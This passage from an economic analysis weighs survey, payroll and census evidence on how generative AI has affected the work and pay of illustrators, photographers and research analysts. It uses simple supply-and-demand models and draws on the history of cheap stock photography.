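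The wording of an invitation can also affect the answers. The Association of Illustrators' 2026 invitation to submit evidence, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, opened with a list of reduced fees, shorter deadlines, imitation of artists' styles and unauthorised use of their work. The association then told readers it would use their answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. It did ask for replies from people whom AI had not affected, but someone who has just read that list is more likely to attribute a recent low fee to AI.

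Doran told a meeting of journalists that *Brave New World?* was published out of concern that the government would not "paint the right picture" of the effect on creators' jobs. Trying to influence the government's account is normal for trade bodies, and it gives them a reason to choose their most alarming figures.

According to Doran's article, 32% of illustrators had lost work to AI, with an average loss of £9,262, compared with 58% of photographers. Image generators can imitate drawings at least as well as photographs, so the gap may instead come from differences in the two groups' clients. Most of the photographers work in advertising, design and editorial, while many of the Society of Authors' illustrators work in publishing. An illustrator surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reported that publishers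 strongly discouraged AI and that advertisers did so less.

### A survey of verified artists

Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University screened respondents more carefully than the trade bodies did. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 378 people who called themselves professional visual artists or had earned any income from making visual art. They recruited 35 through flyers at a convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through a link that the lead researcher asked contacts to share on social media, and they had to provide evidence of their work, such as a portfolio. About three-quarters of all respondents made their living mainly from art.

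Most questions used a scale from negative to positive. Ninety percent of respondents said AI had diminished their opportunities to earn, while 54% said it had diminished their income and 43% were neutral about its effect on their income. As in the photographers' survey, people reported much more harm when describing the market than when describing their own income. This could be because lost opportunities take time to reduce income, or because artists judge the market partly from what other artists say online.

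Checking portfolios keeps out impostors but doesn't make the sample representative. Among respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 92% disliked it strongly. The researchers acknowledge that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effect on the workplace may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views. That makes the finding that 43% were neutral about their income more convincing, since people who strongly dislike AI have little reason to play down the harm it did them.

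### Losses that leave no record

Surveys are still the best source on several kinds of harm. When a client asks a photographer to pitch against an AI proposal and then chooses the AI pictures, no job post disappears from any platform. Clients also bargain down fees, as the interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers showed, and job counts don't measure that.

Artists can report these changes first-hand, without having to guess why they lost a job. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 33% said clients or employers now expected faster work, and 57% said they had less power to negotiate. Some clients now supply AI-generated pictures as a starting point, which changes the illustrator's task without removing the commission. Doran told the Lords committee that some photographers' agents had closed their businesses because of AI. Earnings data would not show these closures if the photographers found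 work another way.

Complaints about fees are common, but there is less evidence on them. Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), based on 882 creative professionals worldwide, found that half felt less financially secure than a year earlier and 18% felt more secure. Nearly 47% of the self-employed earned less than £30,000 a year. The magazine argues that AI pushes fees down by giving clients a cheaper option. This is plausible, but the reported results don't compare fees with those of earlier years or show why respondents felt less secure. A useful survey would ask the same people each year what they charged for a standard job, and how many jobs they lost to AI, to other artists and to cancelled budgets.

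### Surveys by companies that sell AI tools

Surveys by companies that sell AI tools to artists and photographers have much more optimistic results. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, the UK and Japan for *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026). Among US illustrators and artists, 84% were optimistic about their careers and only 16.5% saw AI as a threat to their profession.

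These figures are compatible with the trade bodies' results, because Adobe asked about feelings, not lost commissions. An illustrator can lose work to AI and remain optimistic. The 16.5% also seems to count only people who strongly agreed that AI was a threat, which would leave out those who agreed less strongly. Adobe's breakdown by experience, which it labels as strong agreement, gives similar figures, from 17% to 25%.

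VSCO, which makes a photo app, reported that only 5% of photographers felt threatened by AI (VSCO (2026)). Its 401 respondents included hobbyists, who have no commissions to lose, according to Digital Camera World's *Study shows 83% of photographers use AI*. Aftershoot, which sells AI editing software, surveyed more than 1,000 photographers who already used its product. Digital Camera World's *64% of photographers say clients don’t even notice the use of AI* reported that 81% of them had a better work-life balance. The survey presumably left out photographers who had tried the software and dropped it.

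The effect of recruitment is easiest to see in a simple question that people can answer accurately: whether they use AI.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | Illustrators among its members | 12% had used generative AI |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2025 to 2026 | Visual artists, mostly found through social media | 15% used generative AI in their work |
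| Adobe, 2026 | US illustrators and artists | 34% used AI every day |
| Creative Boom, 2026 | Creative professionals worldwide | 86% used AI tools in their work |
| VSCO, 2026 | Working photographers | 96% had used AI tools |

The results differ partly because the surveys were done at different times, covered different trades and defined AI differently, since a tool that removes dust from a photograph is AI but isn't generative. But Jiang and colleagues and Adobe surveyed similar people within a year of each other, and more than twice as many used AI daily in Adobe's survey as used it at all in Jiang's. If recruitment can change answers to a simple factual question that much, it can change answers about lost work at least as much.

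Each publisher benefits from its own result. Trade bodies can use larger reported losses to argue for payment and tighter copyright rules. Adobe and VSCO gain if artists and investors believe that professionals welcome AI, and Adobe describes the undecided, the largest group in its survey, as "still reachable". Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) also concludes, partly from job postings, that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing it. Jiang and colleagues have no product to sell, but the lead researcher is also a professional illustrator, and their paper argues for helping artists who refuse to use AI.

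Survey results deserve more weight when the publisher would have preferred different ones. The photographers' association had nothing to gain from reporting that its members' income rose by 10%. Adobe also had nothing to gain from reporting that 48% of US illustrators and artists strongly agree that AI companies should not train on artists' work without consent, or that only 59% of British illustrators are optimistic about their careers.

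## Employment and pay records for artists and analysts

Government statistics and payroll records cover people whether or not they think AI has cost them work, so they avoid the main weakness of the trade-body surveys. They show how many people hold a job and what it pays, but not why either number changed. Payroll records also leave out freelancers.

### Who the official figures count

The median craft or fine artist employed in the United States earned $56,260 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau includes illustrators in this group but counts them with painters and sculptors, so it has no separate figure for them. It also has no separate category for analysts at research-advisory firms. Many of them are probably counted as market research analysts, along with a much larger number of marketing specialists.

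The table gives approximate figures for 2024. The pay column covers employees only.

| Occupation | People working | Self-employed | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft and fine artists, including illustrators | 50,000 | about half | $56,000 |
| Photographers | 150,000 | about two-thirds | $42,500 |
| Graphic designers | 265,000 | about a fifth | $61,000 |
| Market research analysts | 940,000 | under a tenth | $77,000 |

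The agency's main pay survey collects data from employers about the staff on their payroll, so it covers only about 50,000 of the 150,000 photographers. If 10,000 self-employed photographers stopped working for themselves, its count would not fall, and it would rise if some of them took staff photography jobs. The American Community Survey, run by the Census Bureau, collects data from households instead, so it includes self-employed people. But it records only one job for each person, so it counts an illustrator who takes up teaching as a teacher and omits the illustration work of a teacher who draws book covers in the evenings.

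Median pay for fine artists fell 12.1% after inflation between 2015 and 2025, to $55,490, according to Adobe's *Economic State of Creative Professions*. It fell 1.2% for graphic designers, to $62,960, and rose 17.4% for special effects artists and animators. Image generators were available for only about the last three of those ten years, so these figures don't show whether AI affected pay.

### Artists in more and less exposed occupations

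The most direct study of artists' jobs and pay is *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025) by Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University who also works for the polling company Gallup. It uses data from the employer and household surveys for 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations more and less exposed to generative AI, using difference-in-differences.

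*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, a summary for Gallup, gives exposure scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, and 0.50 for art directors. Craft artists score about 0.27, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04.

Earnings in occupations more exposed to generative AI did not fall relative to less exposed ones. The employer survey estimates are slightly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the household survey, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, and the gain shrank somewhat in 2024. Employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis. In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis calls the earnings results "somewhat positive" and warns that the effects may change as the technology and its adoption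 develop.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay by 2024, but they are less relevant to illustrators than the study's title suggests. The score measures exposure to language models, so the comparison group may include occupations that image generators hurt. Teutloff and colleagues' freelance study has the same problem.

The weaker employment growth in 2023 also has an explanation unrelated to AI. Dancers and actors lost work during the pandemic and were still regaining it in 2022 and 2023. Their recovery would make composers and art directors look weak by comparison even if AI had no effect. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 would have reduced actors' employment, and it is unclear which effect was larger.

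The employer survey is also slow to reflect changes, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines six half-yearly rounds to produce each year's figures. Only one of the six rounds behind the May 2023 figures came after ChatGPT's launch.

Hours changed more clearly than pay. Makridis found that artists in exposed occupations began working longer in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. His own account of the research, the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, suggests that artists were producing more versions and experimenting more. But most of the 2022 increase came before ChatGPT existed, so something else must have started it. Longer hours also make the earnings result less reassuring. For example, if an artist's yearly earnings rise 2% while hours rise 5%, hourly pay falls about 3%.

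Makridis also used Gallup's worker surveys, in which about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists used it mainly for ideas, drafts and small tasks. This is consistent with AI assisting artists, but it doesn't rule out substitution, because clients usually decide whether to replace an illustrator with an image generator, and a survey of artists doesn't include them.

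### Adobe's count of job postings

Adobe counted about 10,500 US job postings for creative professionals in September 2025 and 11,300 in April 2026, and it presents this 8% rise as a sign that creative hiring is up.

Adobe took the September postings from the job site Indeed and two portfolio sites for designers, Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe took the April postings from Revelio Labs, a company that collects employment data. The difference of 800 postings between the two counts could easily come from this change of source. Adobe classified 38% of about 28,000 postings as creative professional jobs in September, and 45% of about 25,000 in April. If the share had stayed at 38%, the number of creative postings would have fallen by about a tenth.

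Even with a single source, two months would be too few for a fair comparison, which needs the same month in several years because employers hire at different rates in autumn and spring. Adobe acknowledges that six months of data do not show a long-term trend and that job postings are not hires. AI may also have weakened the link between postings and hires, because tools that write job adverts make it easier for employers to post them without serious plans to hire.

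Most of the increase came from postings that asked for AI skills, which rose from about 1,050 to 1,700, or from 10% to 15% of the total. Postings that did not mention AI rose by less than 2%. Some of the 1,700 may be ordinary design jobs whose adverts now mention AI skills, so they are weak evidence that AI is creating work. Photographers made up 6% of the AI-skill postings, or about 100 nationwide, and Adobe's breakdown doesn't list illustrators.

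Adobe has the same commercial interest here as in its survey of artists, but it published its methods, so outsiders can see that the source changed. The comparison is best read as weak evidence against a steep fall in creative hiring that winter, and it doesn't cover commissions or freelance contracts.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most of the wider argument over AI and employment is about people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups.

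Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two job groups most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers in exposed jobs show no comparable gap, and total employment did not fall.

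Firms caused the gap by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as in less exposed ones, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to hand over whole tasks, and did not appear where people mainly use it to improve their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put market research analysts in the most exposed fifth of occupations and graphic designers in the next fifth. The 19% figure includes both, but much larger occupations, such as customer service, accounting and software development, dominate that average. Employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations, which could include market research analysts.

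Their main exposure score, like Makridis's, measures what language models can do. With a score designed for image generators, which is more relevant to designers, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth still fell by at least 10%, as it did with four other scores.

The sample represents analysts at large firms far better than it represents artists. It has very few firms with fewer than ten employees, which excludes many design studios, and it cannot include self-employed people. Photographers and fine artists are not among the fifty largest occupations in any of the five groups.

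The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth by 2.2 percentage points in the survey, against 13.2 points in the ADP records. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. Advertising agencies and research firms mostly belong to that sector, so its larger gap is probably the better guide to their junior staff, although it covers the whole sector.

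### Removing the business cycle

The 19% is a simple comparison, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present it as the effect of AI. To estimate that effect more closely, researchers account for other factors that could have reduced employment in exposed jobs.

They begin by comparing jobs within the same firm. Let *n* be the number of people that firm *f* employs in exposure group *q* in month *t*. The model is

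log E[*n*] = *a*(*f*, *q*) + *b*(*f*, *t*) + *g*(*q*, *t*).

Here E[*n*] is the expected value of *n*, *a* accounts for how many people the firm normally employs in that group, and *b* accounts for anything that affects the whole firm in that month, such as a lost customer or a costly loan. After these adjustments, *g* is the change in exposed jobs relative to other jobs at the same firms.

In an invented example, employment in the three years after ChatGPT's launch falls 12% in jobs exposed to AI and 7% in other jobs at the same firms, a difference of 5 percentage points. If exposed jobs had already been losing ground to the others by one point a year before the launch, and that trend would have continued anyway, it accounts for 3 of the 5 points. AI might have caused the other 2 points, a sixth of the 12% fall.

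Both subtractions can understate AI's effect. If an illustration studio loses clients to image generators and lays off its designers and its bookkeeper alike, the whole loss would be attributed to a general problem at the studio, and the comparison within the firm would show no AI effect. If the earlier trend was about to end anyway, subtracting it removes 3 points that AI did cause.

The harder problem in the actual data is choosing which earlier trend to subtract. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. By November 2022 it had returned to its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 points further. A researcher who measures the trend from before the pandemic to November 2022 finds no change and subtracts nothing, while one who starts at the peak finds a fall of 13 points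 in under two and a half years. If that second trend had continued to June 2026, it would have produced a further fall of about 19 points, more than the 17 points observed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a hiring boom should return employment to normal, not push it lower. This is a good argument against post-pandemic hiring as the full explanation, but it does not rule out a lasting cause that began in the pandemic, such as remote work or disrupted schooling.

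To control for interest rates, they compared occupations that were estimated to have responded similarly to past rate changes. The estimated fall for the most exposed fifth was 17.8 points with this control and 17.9 without it. However, the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how higher rates affected advertising agencies and software firms in 2022. In Frank and colleagues' unemployment-claims data, by contrast, exposure had no significant effect after controlling for interest rates.

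Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, describe government data that fall between these two results. Tucker found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell 12.4%, and attributed up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, which would leave at least 9 percentage points for other causes. Meng and Chen also note similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008 to 2009, long before generative AI, so employment of young office workers evidently falls when firms stop hiring for any reason.

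Controlling for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimated fall shrank from 18 points to 9. The lower figure is better if graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the control may remove part of AI's real effect. The effect is therefore better treated as a range between the two figures.

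The estimates within firms are in the same direction as the main result but less precise. An earlier version of the study led with a 13% fall after adjusting for each firm's circumstances, compared with an unadjusted gap of 15%. The adjusted figures later proved sensitive to how the researchers prepared the data, and the study now leads with the unadjusted figure.

### France, Canada and Denmark

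Other countries provide a partial check on the American evidence, because their interest rates, schools and labour laws differ. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the American pattern and suggests that beginners seeking staff jobs at French agencies face more trouble than the designers already there. However, the French evidence is mostly not about image-making. Insee (2026), France's statistics office, names computer programming as the clearest case of falling employment among exposed sectors.

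Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, whereas in the American payroll data, employment of young people in such jobs grew. A fall in hiring of young designers in Toronto would therefore be poor evidence of AI's effect unless it was larger than the fall in other jobs.

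Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that studies in Denmark up to 2025 put the effects of AI on workers below 1%. Later Danish research did find a decline among young workers, but Meng and Chen note that it was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the largest falls there. American evidence points more towards AI, because young people in the most exposed jobs lost most in the states where people use Claude most. But those states also differ in many other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

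These studies count employees or hires, so none of them covers self-employed illustrators and photographers. They are relevant to photography and illustration mainly through staff jobs, which some people take before going freelance. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms have adopted it only modestly.

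### How large a fall these data could miss

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected one. Workers reported that AI saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen asked whether employment data for the US workforce as a whole could rule out the worst case, in which employers cut jobs to match all the hours saved.

In the worst case, an occupation that does 10% of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs. The monthly US household survey could not rule out a loss of that size, since its data are compatible with a loss of up to 3.9%. This comparison depends on several assumptions, including that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation. The null results leave room for job losses but do not show that any occurred.

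Artistic occupations are much harder to measure. Meng and Chen also compared 686 occupations using the employer survey, and the standard error of their estimate was 0.76 percentage points. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so this comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 2%. If a study of artists had only 25 occupations, each as noisy as the average one, its standard error would be about five times larger, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 11%. Makridis's finding of no clear change in employment is therefore compatible with a fall of several percent.

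The American Community Survey reaches about one person in a hundred each year, which limits what it can show about single occupations. If *n* people in an occupation answer each year, the smallest change between two years that the survey would probably detect is roughly 2.8 × √(2/*n*). The last column assumes that one worker in twelve is aged 22 to 25.

| Occupation | Respondents a year | Smallest detectable fall, all ages | Smallest detectable fall, ages 22 to 25 |
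|---|---|---|---|
| Craft and fine artists | 500 | 18% | 61% |
| Photographers | 1,500 | 10% | 35% |
| Graphic designers | 2,650 | 8% | 27% |
| Market research analysts | 9,400 | 4% | 14% |

These limits are somewhat optimistic because they leave out the uncertainty from how the survey selects and weights households. Combining several years of data would lower them but make it harder to tell when a change began.

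If AI had cut the number of American photographers by 7% between 2022 and 2024, this survey would probably not have shown it. The survey would also usually miss a 19% gap among young graphic designers, but would probably show the same gap among young market research analysts. Income-tax records would be better for tracking artists, since they cover everyone who reports self-employment income and have no sampling error.

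## Why short-run falls do not reveal long-run supply

Better records would show how many artists and analysts are working now, but not how many will be working in ten years or what they will earn. People who have spent years learning a trade usually stay in it for a while when pay drops, because their skills are worth less elsewhere. Over time, some leave or retrain, and fewer newcomers replace those who retire. A fall in demand shows up first as lower pay and later as fewer workers, so early figures can be a poor guide to long-run pay and employment.

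### How a fall in demand divides between price and quantity

Suppose clients want *d* percent less illustration than before at the going price. Fees fall, which brings some clients back and drives some illustrators away, until illustrators offer as much work as clients want.

Let *p* and *q* be the percentage changes in price and quantity, *s* the supply elasticity, and *e* the size of the demand elasticity. Illustrators' decisions give *q* = *sp*, and clients' decisions give *q* = −*d* − *ep*. Both must hold at once, so

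*p* = −*d* / (*s* + *e*) and *q* = −*ds* / (*s* + *e*).

The table uses *d* = 10% and *e* = 1, with invented values of *s* for the first year and for ten years later.

| | First year, *s* = 0.25 | Ten years later, *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −8% | −2% |
| Quantity | −2% | −8% |
| Clients' total spending | about −10% | about −10% |

If every illustrator keeps the same workload, two in a hundred leave in the first year and the rest earn 8% less. Ten years later, eight in a hundred have left and the rest earn 2% less than at the start. First-year data would therefore overstate the lasting pay cut fourfold and show only a quarter of the lasting job losses.

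Counts of work are also hard to interpret without prices. A 2% fall in quantity could come from a 10% fall in demand when *s* is 0.25, with most of the job losses still to come, or from a 2.5% fall in demand when *s* is 4, with the adjustment already over. Price data would distinguish the two cases, since prices fall 8% in the first and 0.5% in the second. The freelance-platform studies have good counts of job posts but poor data on what freelancers charged.

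Supply can also change quickly. Using US household surveys, Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, shows that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 400,000 in 2000 to 500,000 in 2013, then passed 800,000 by 2017 as Uber and similar apps spread. Driving needs little training, so the long-run adjustment happened within four years. Learning to illustrate takes longer, but many illustrators and photographers are self-employed and can cut their hours without leaving the trade.

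### Growth that arrives later

Cheaper production can also create work. If AI makes it cheap to publish a game or a book, more people will publish them, and some will pay an illustrator for the parts that matter most to them. If AI replaces 10% of illustrators' work at current prices and new projects eventually add 15%, demand rises by 5%, so *d* is −5%. With *s* = 4, price then rises 1% and quantity rises 4%.

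The loss would probably come first, because a client can replace an illustrator in an afternoon, while a new publisher may take years to find customers. If new projects had added only 3% by the end of the first year, *d* would be 7%. With *s* = 0.25, price would fall 5.6% and quantity 1.4%. The early change would then be in the opposite direction from the lasting one.

Digital tools had this kind of effect on several creative trades before AI. Waldfogel found that the number of self-employed Americans filing tax returns in creative industries rose from about half a million in 1997 to a million in 2016. Their total earnings rose from roughly $16 billion to $24 billion after inflation, while average earnings fell from $30,000 to $24,000. Photographers, whom Waldfogel tracked separately in household surveys, were the exception, as their total earnings did not rise.

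Recent evidence also counts against this kind of growth for human-made stock images. On the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, sales rose after AI pictures arrived, but buyers chose fewer human-made ones. Any growth for illustrators would have to come from work that clients still want a person to do.

### Artists who withdraw their work

The formulas so far assume that artists respond only to price. Artists may also stop offering pictures because they object to how AI companies use their work, so the number of pictures on offer can fall even if demand stays the same.

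Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied such a case on Unsplash, the free picture site. In August 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 photographs for companies to train AI on. The researchers compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with others on the site. Those in the release then uploaded nearly 40% fewer new pictures.

Substitution cannot explain most of the drop in uploads. Uploads were already down 34% before August 2022, while the public still had hardly any image generators to use instead. The gap then widened to 49%, perhaps because photographers could now see what the training data was for. Professionals cut back more than amateurs. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training.

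The photographers' posting on Instagram did not change, so they seem to have withdrawn from Unsplash without giving up photography. Someone who saw only Unsplash's upload figures might have concluded that two-fifths of the work had disappeared.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found a similar fall in posting on DeviantArt, an art-sharing site that launched its own image generator in November 2022. The site initially included members' artworks in the training data unless they opted out, but reversed this default two days later. Digital artists who did not use AI then posted 21% fewer works than they otherwise would have, an estimate that uses makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts as the comparison group. Those who also used Instagram did not post less there. On Pixiv, Kim and colleagues found that illustrators lost viewers' attention as their posting fell, but Lin found no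 sign that AI pictures drew viewers away from DeviantArt's artists. Similar falls in posting can therefore have different causes.

Two Chinese art sites are an even clearer case, because they took opposite positions on AI within two weeks of each other. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art on 22 February 2023. Lofter opened an AI profile-picture tool on 6 March, but its members objected, and two days later it said it had taken the tool offline. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compared members of each site with people who had joined earlier, at the same number of months after their first post.

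Posting on Lofter fell by about 9% in the first month and 16% in each of the next two, according to the study's appendix, *Platform AI Policies*. It was still lower six months after the launch, although the tool had been available for only two days. Posting on Graffiti Kingdom rose by 1% to 3%. These estimates are uncertain. Other methods give a monthly fall of 3% to 13% for Lofter, and an earlier paper that Lin cites gives 40% to 50%. Other AI tools were also spreading that spring, and the comparison with earlier members does not remove their influence. But those tools should also have reduced posting on Graffiti Kingdom, where it rose.

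The tool lasted only two days, so it cannot have taken much work from anyone. The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) reports that only 7% of members' complaints concerned the tool itself, while the rest were about being replaced, poor quality and copyright. Some artists evidently posted less because they expected demand to fall, so AI reduced posting before it had reduced demand.

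Prices can help distinguish withdrawal from lost demand. If artists withdraw 10% of their work at every price, then with *s* = 0.25 and *e* = 1 the quantity sold falls 8% and the price rises 8%. A fall in demand lowers the price instead. Posting on these sites is mostly free, so there are no prices to check in these studies. On a site that also sells AI pictures, the price might hardly rise after artists withdraw work, because buyers could switch to AI pictures.

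### Who enters the trade, and with what skills

Long-run supply depends heavily on people who have not yet entered these professions. Applications to art, design and photography courses are an early sign of their plans, but applications also depend on fees and the number of school-leavers, and many people enter without taking a course. Adobe surveyed 3,300 people in eleven countries training for creative work, and 56% of those in the United States had no formal creative education. Falling applications could therefore mean that fewer people are entering, or that they are learning in other ways.

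Adobe estimates that about twelve million American adults are training to move into creative work within two years, about three times the number of creative professionals and creative students combined. This is not believable as a forecast, because even if only one in twenty succeeded, the 600,000 entrants would outnumber all the American illustrators, photographers, graphic designers and fine artists in the official figures. The estimate is better read as a sign of how many people are interested in creative work. Adobe says its research doesn't predict long-term employment.

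The survey is more useful for showing who these people are. In the United States, 93% were moving from non-creative jobs, most often in engineering, finance or management, and 77% called AI extremely or very important to their future creative career. Someone with an accountant's salary can take weekend illustration work for fees that a full-time illustrator could not live on. If many do, low fees will reduce supply less than the simple model predicts, and pay may never recover.

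Beginners also get practice and a portfolio from jobs such as making pictures for social media. Some of the professionals Adobe interviewed were doing fewer of these jobs because clients now generate the pictures themselves. If such jobs disappear, the number of experienced illustrators may fall years later, even if demand for them has held up.

People already in the trade may lose skills too. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients increasingly make a first version with AI and then pay a freelancer less to correct it than they once paid for original work. A writer who spends the day correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. Rajpal's is a position paper that draws on ongoing interviews with freelancers, and it does not measure skills or pay.

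Rajpal uses translation as a precedent. As machine translation improved, many translators moved from writing translations to revising machine drafts for lower rates, even though fixing a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than writing a new one. Illustrators who correct generated pictures could also be paid less. Loss of skill would make supply slow to recover, since an illustrator can leave in a month but a replacement needs years of practice. If clients later wanted more original drawing, fees for the few who could still do it might rise sharply.

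### Cheap stock photography

Photographers faced an earlier shock when cheap stock photographs arrived, and enough time has passed to see its full effects. In the 1990s clients paid a licence fee that depended on how they used a picture, and the photographer normally received half, according to CEPIC, the European picture-agency association. Around 2001 Getty began raising the average price of its simpler, royalty-free licences from about $95 to $240. Websites such as iStock then began selling pictures by amateurs and designers for about a dollar.

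Selling Stock's *Going Pro* says most professionals did not at first see microstock sites as competition, because the pictures were poor and the buyers were small businesses that had never been able to afford professional work. In 2007 iStock sold 17.75 million pictures for about $4 each, according to Pickerell (2015) in *Stock Photography*. Getty's more expensive collections sold fewer than two million that year, so most of iStock's sales must have been new demand. Selling Stock's *Is Microstock Diluting RF and RM Revenue?* guessed that Getty had lost about 40,000 royalty-free sales in 2006, but warned that nobody could measure the loss well.

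Within a few years observers were predicting the end of the profession. The French Ministry of Culture (2007) thought the new licences threatened photographers' careers. In 2010 a *New York Times* article, which P2P Foundation excerpts, quoted a magazine editor as saying very few professionals were "not hurting". Columbia Journalism Review's *Picture This* (2010) pointed out that cheap pictures made staff photographers look like a luxury to newspapers whose revenue was already falling. The recession and the decline of print were hurting photographers at the same time, just as high interest rates and AI have both hurt illustrators since 2022.

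In Waldfogel's household data, the number of photographers in the United States rose from about 150,000 in 2000 to nearly 250,000 in 2016. Total earnings did not rise, so the average photographer's earnings must have fallen by about two-fifths. The official estimate for 2024 is 150,000, but it uses a different method, so the lower figure does not show that 100,000 people have left since 2016.

Waldfogel found that, across the creative occupations, earnings held steady at the top and in the middle but fell at the bottom. Newcomers with small incomes therefore seem to explain much of the fall in average earnings. They are unlikely to explain all of it for photographers, whose average fell by two-fifths, because an average cannot easily fall that far while the middle and the top hold steady.

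Some experienced contributors eventually left. iStock cut the royalty for its non-exclusive contributors from 20% to between 15% and 19% in 2011. Pickerell checked 430 of its top earners and found that nearly half had added fewer than 100 pictures in 2013 and 2014 together, although they had more than 5,000 each on the site. More of the new pictures came from hobbyists and from people in countries with low living costs. The simple model predicts that fees will partly recover as people leave, but here newcomers who could accept lower fees replaced those who left.

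Early observers who were unconcerned did not foresee that cheap pictures would improve enough for Getty's own customers to switch to them. Those who later raised the alarm were largely right about pay but wrong about how many people would do the work.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Exposure to Risk* (2026), a freelance photojournalist who joined the *Wall Street Journal*'s contract photographers in 2010 recalls similar predictions about smartphones in 2007 and Instagram in 2010. Such memories come from people who stayed, because those who lost their living are less likely to write about the profession. The article is about a new *Journal* contract that photographers say opens their work to AI training.

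### Tools that keep improving

Stock photography is an imperfect guide to the effects of AI. Someone still had to take each cheap photograph on iStock, so the growth in sales brought in more photographers, but a client who generates a picture with AI does not bring in a photographer.

AI is also improving faster than cheap stock sites did. Those sites took most of a decade to move from poor pictures for small businesses to serious competition for Getty's best customers. The best AI agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. An illustrator who spends two years retraining for a task that AI does badly may find that AI does it well by the end. For example, Rajpal expects the work of correcting AI's output to shrink as the tools improve and make fewer mistakes.

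If demand keeps falling, the market may never settle at its long-run position. Suppose demand drops by a further 10% of its original level each year for three years. The formulas are only approximate for changes this large, but they give a price 24% lower and a quantity 6% lower if hardly anyone has left (*s* = 0.25). If people have had time to leave (*s* = 4), price is 6% lower and quantity 24% lower. Each new fall comes while people are still adjusting to the last one, so pay could stay low for much longer than after a single shock.

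Fast progress can also drive people away too early. A student who expects image generators to take most commissions by 2030 may choose another course now, while clients still want illustrators. A fall in the number of illustrators would then overstate how much demand had already fallen, and the smaller supply could push fees up for a while.

### Analysts and the firms that employ them

If Gartner cut pay, its analysts could stay in the occupation by moving to Forrester, a software company or a client's own research team, or by setting up alone. The supply of analysts to any one firm is therefore much more elastic than the supply to the occupation, so falling demand at one firm will mostly reduce the number of jobs there and hardly lower pay.

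Suppose demand for the work of a firm's 1,000 analysts falls by 10%, with *s* = 4 and *e* = 1. The firm ends up with 920 analysts earning 2% less. If 50 of the 80 who leave find similar work elsewhere, the occupation has lost 30 jobs. If clients also hire 50 new analysts to check what AI tools produce, the occupation has gained 20 jobs overall. The firm's shareholders lose money in both cases, so we cannot tell from its share price whether the occupation has grown or shrunk.

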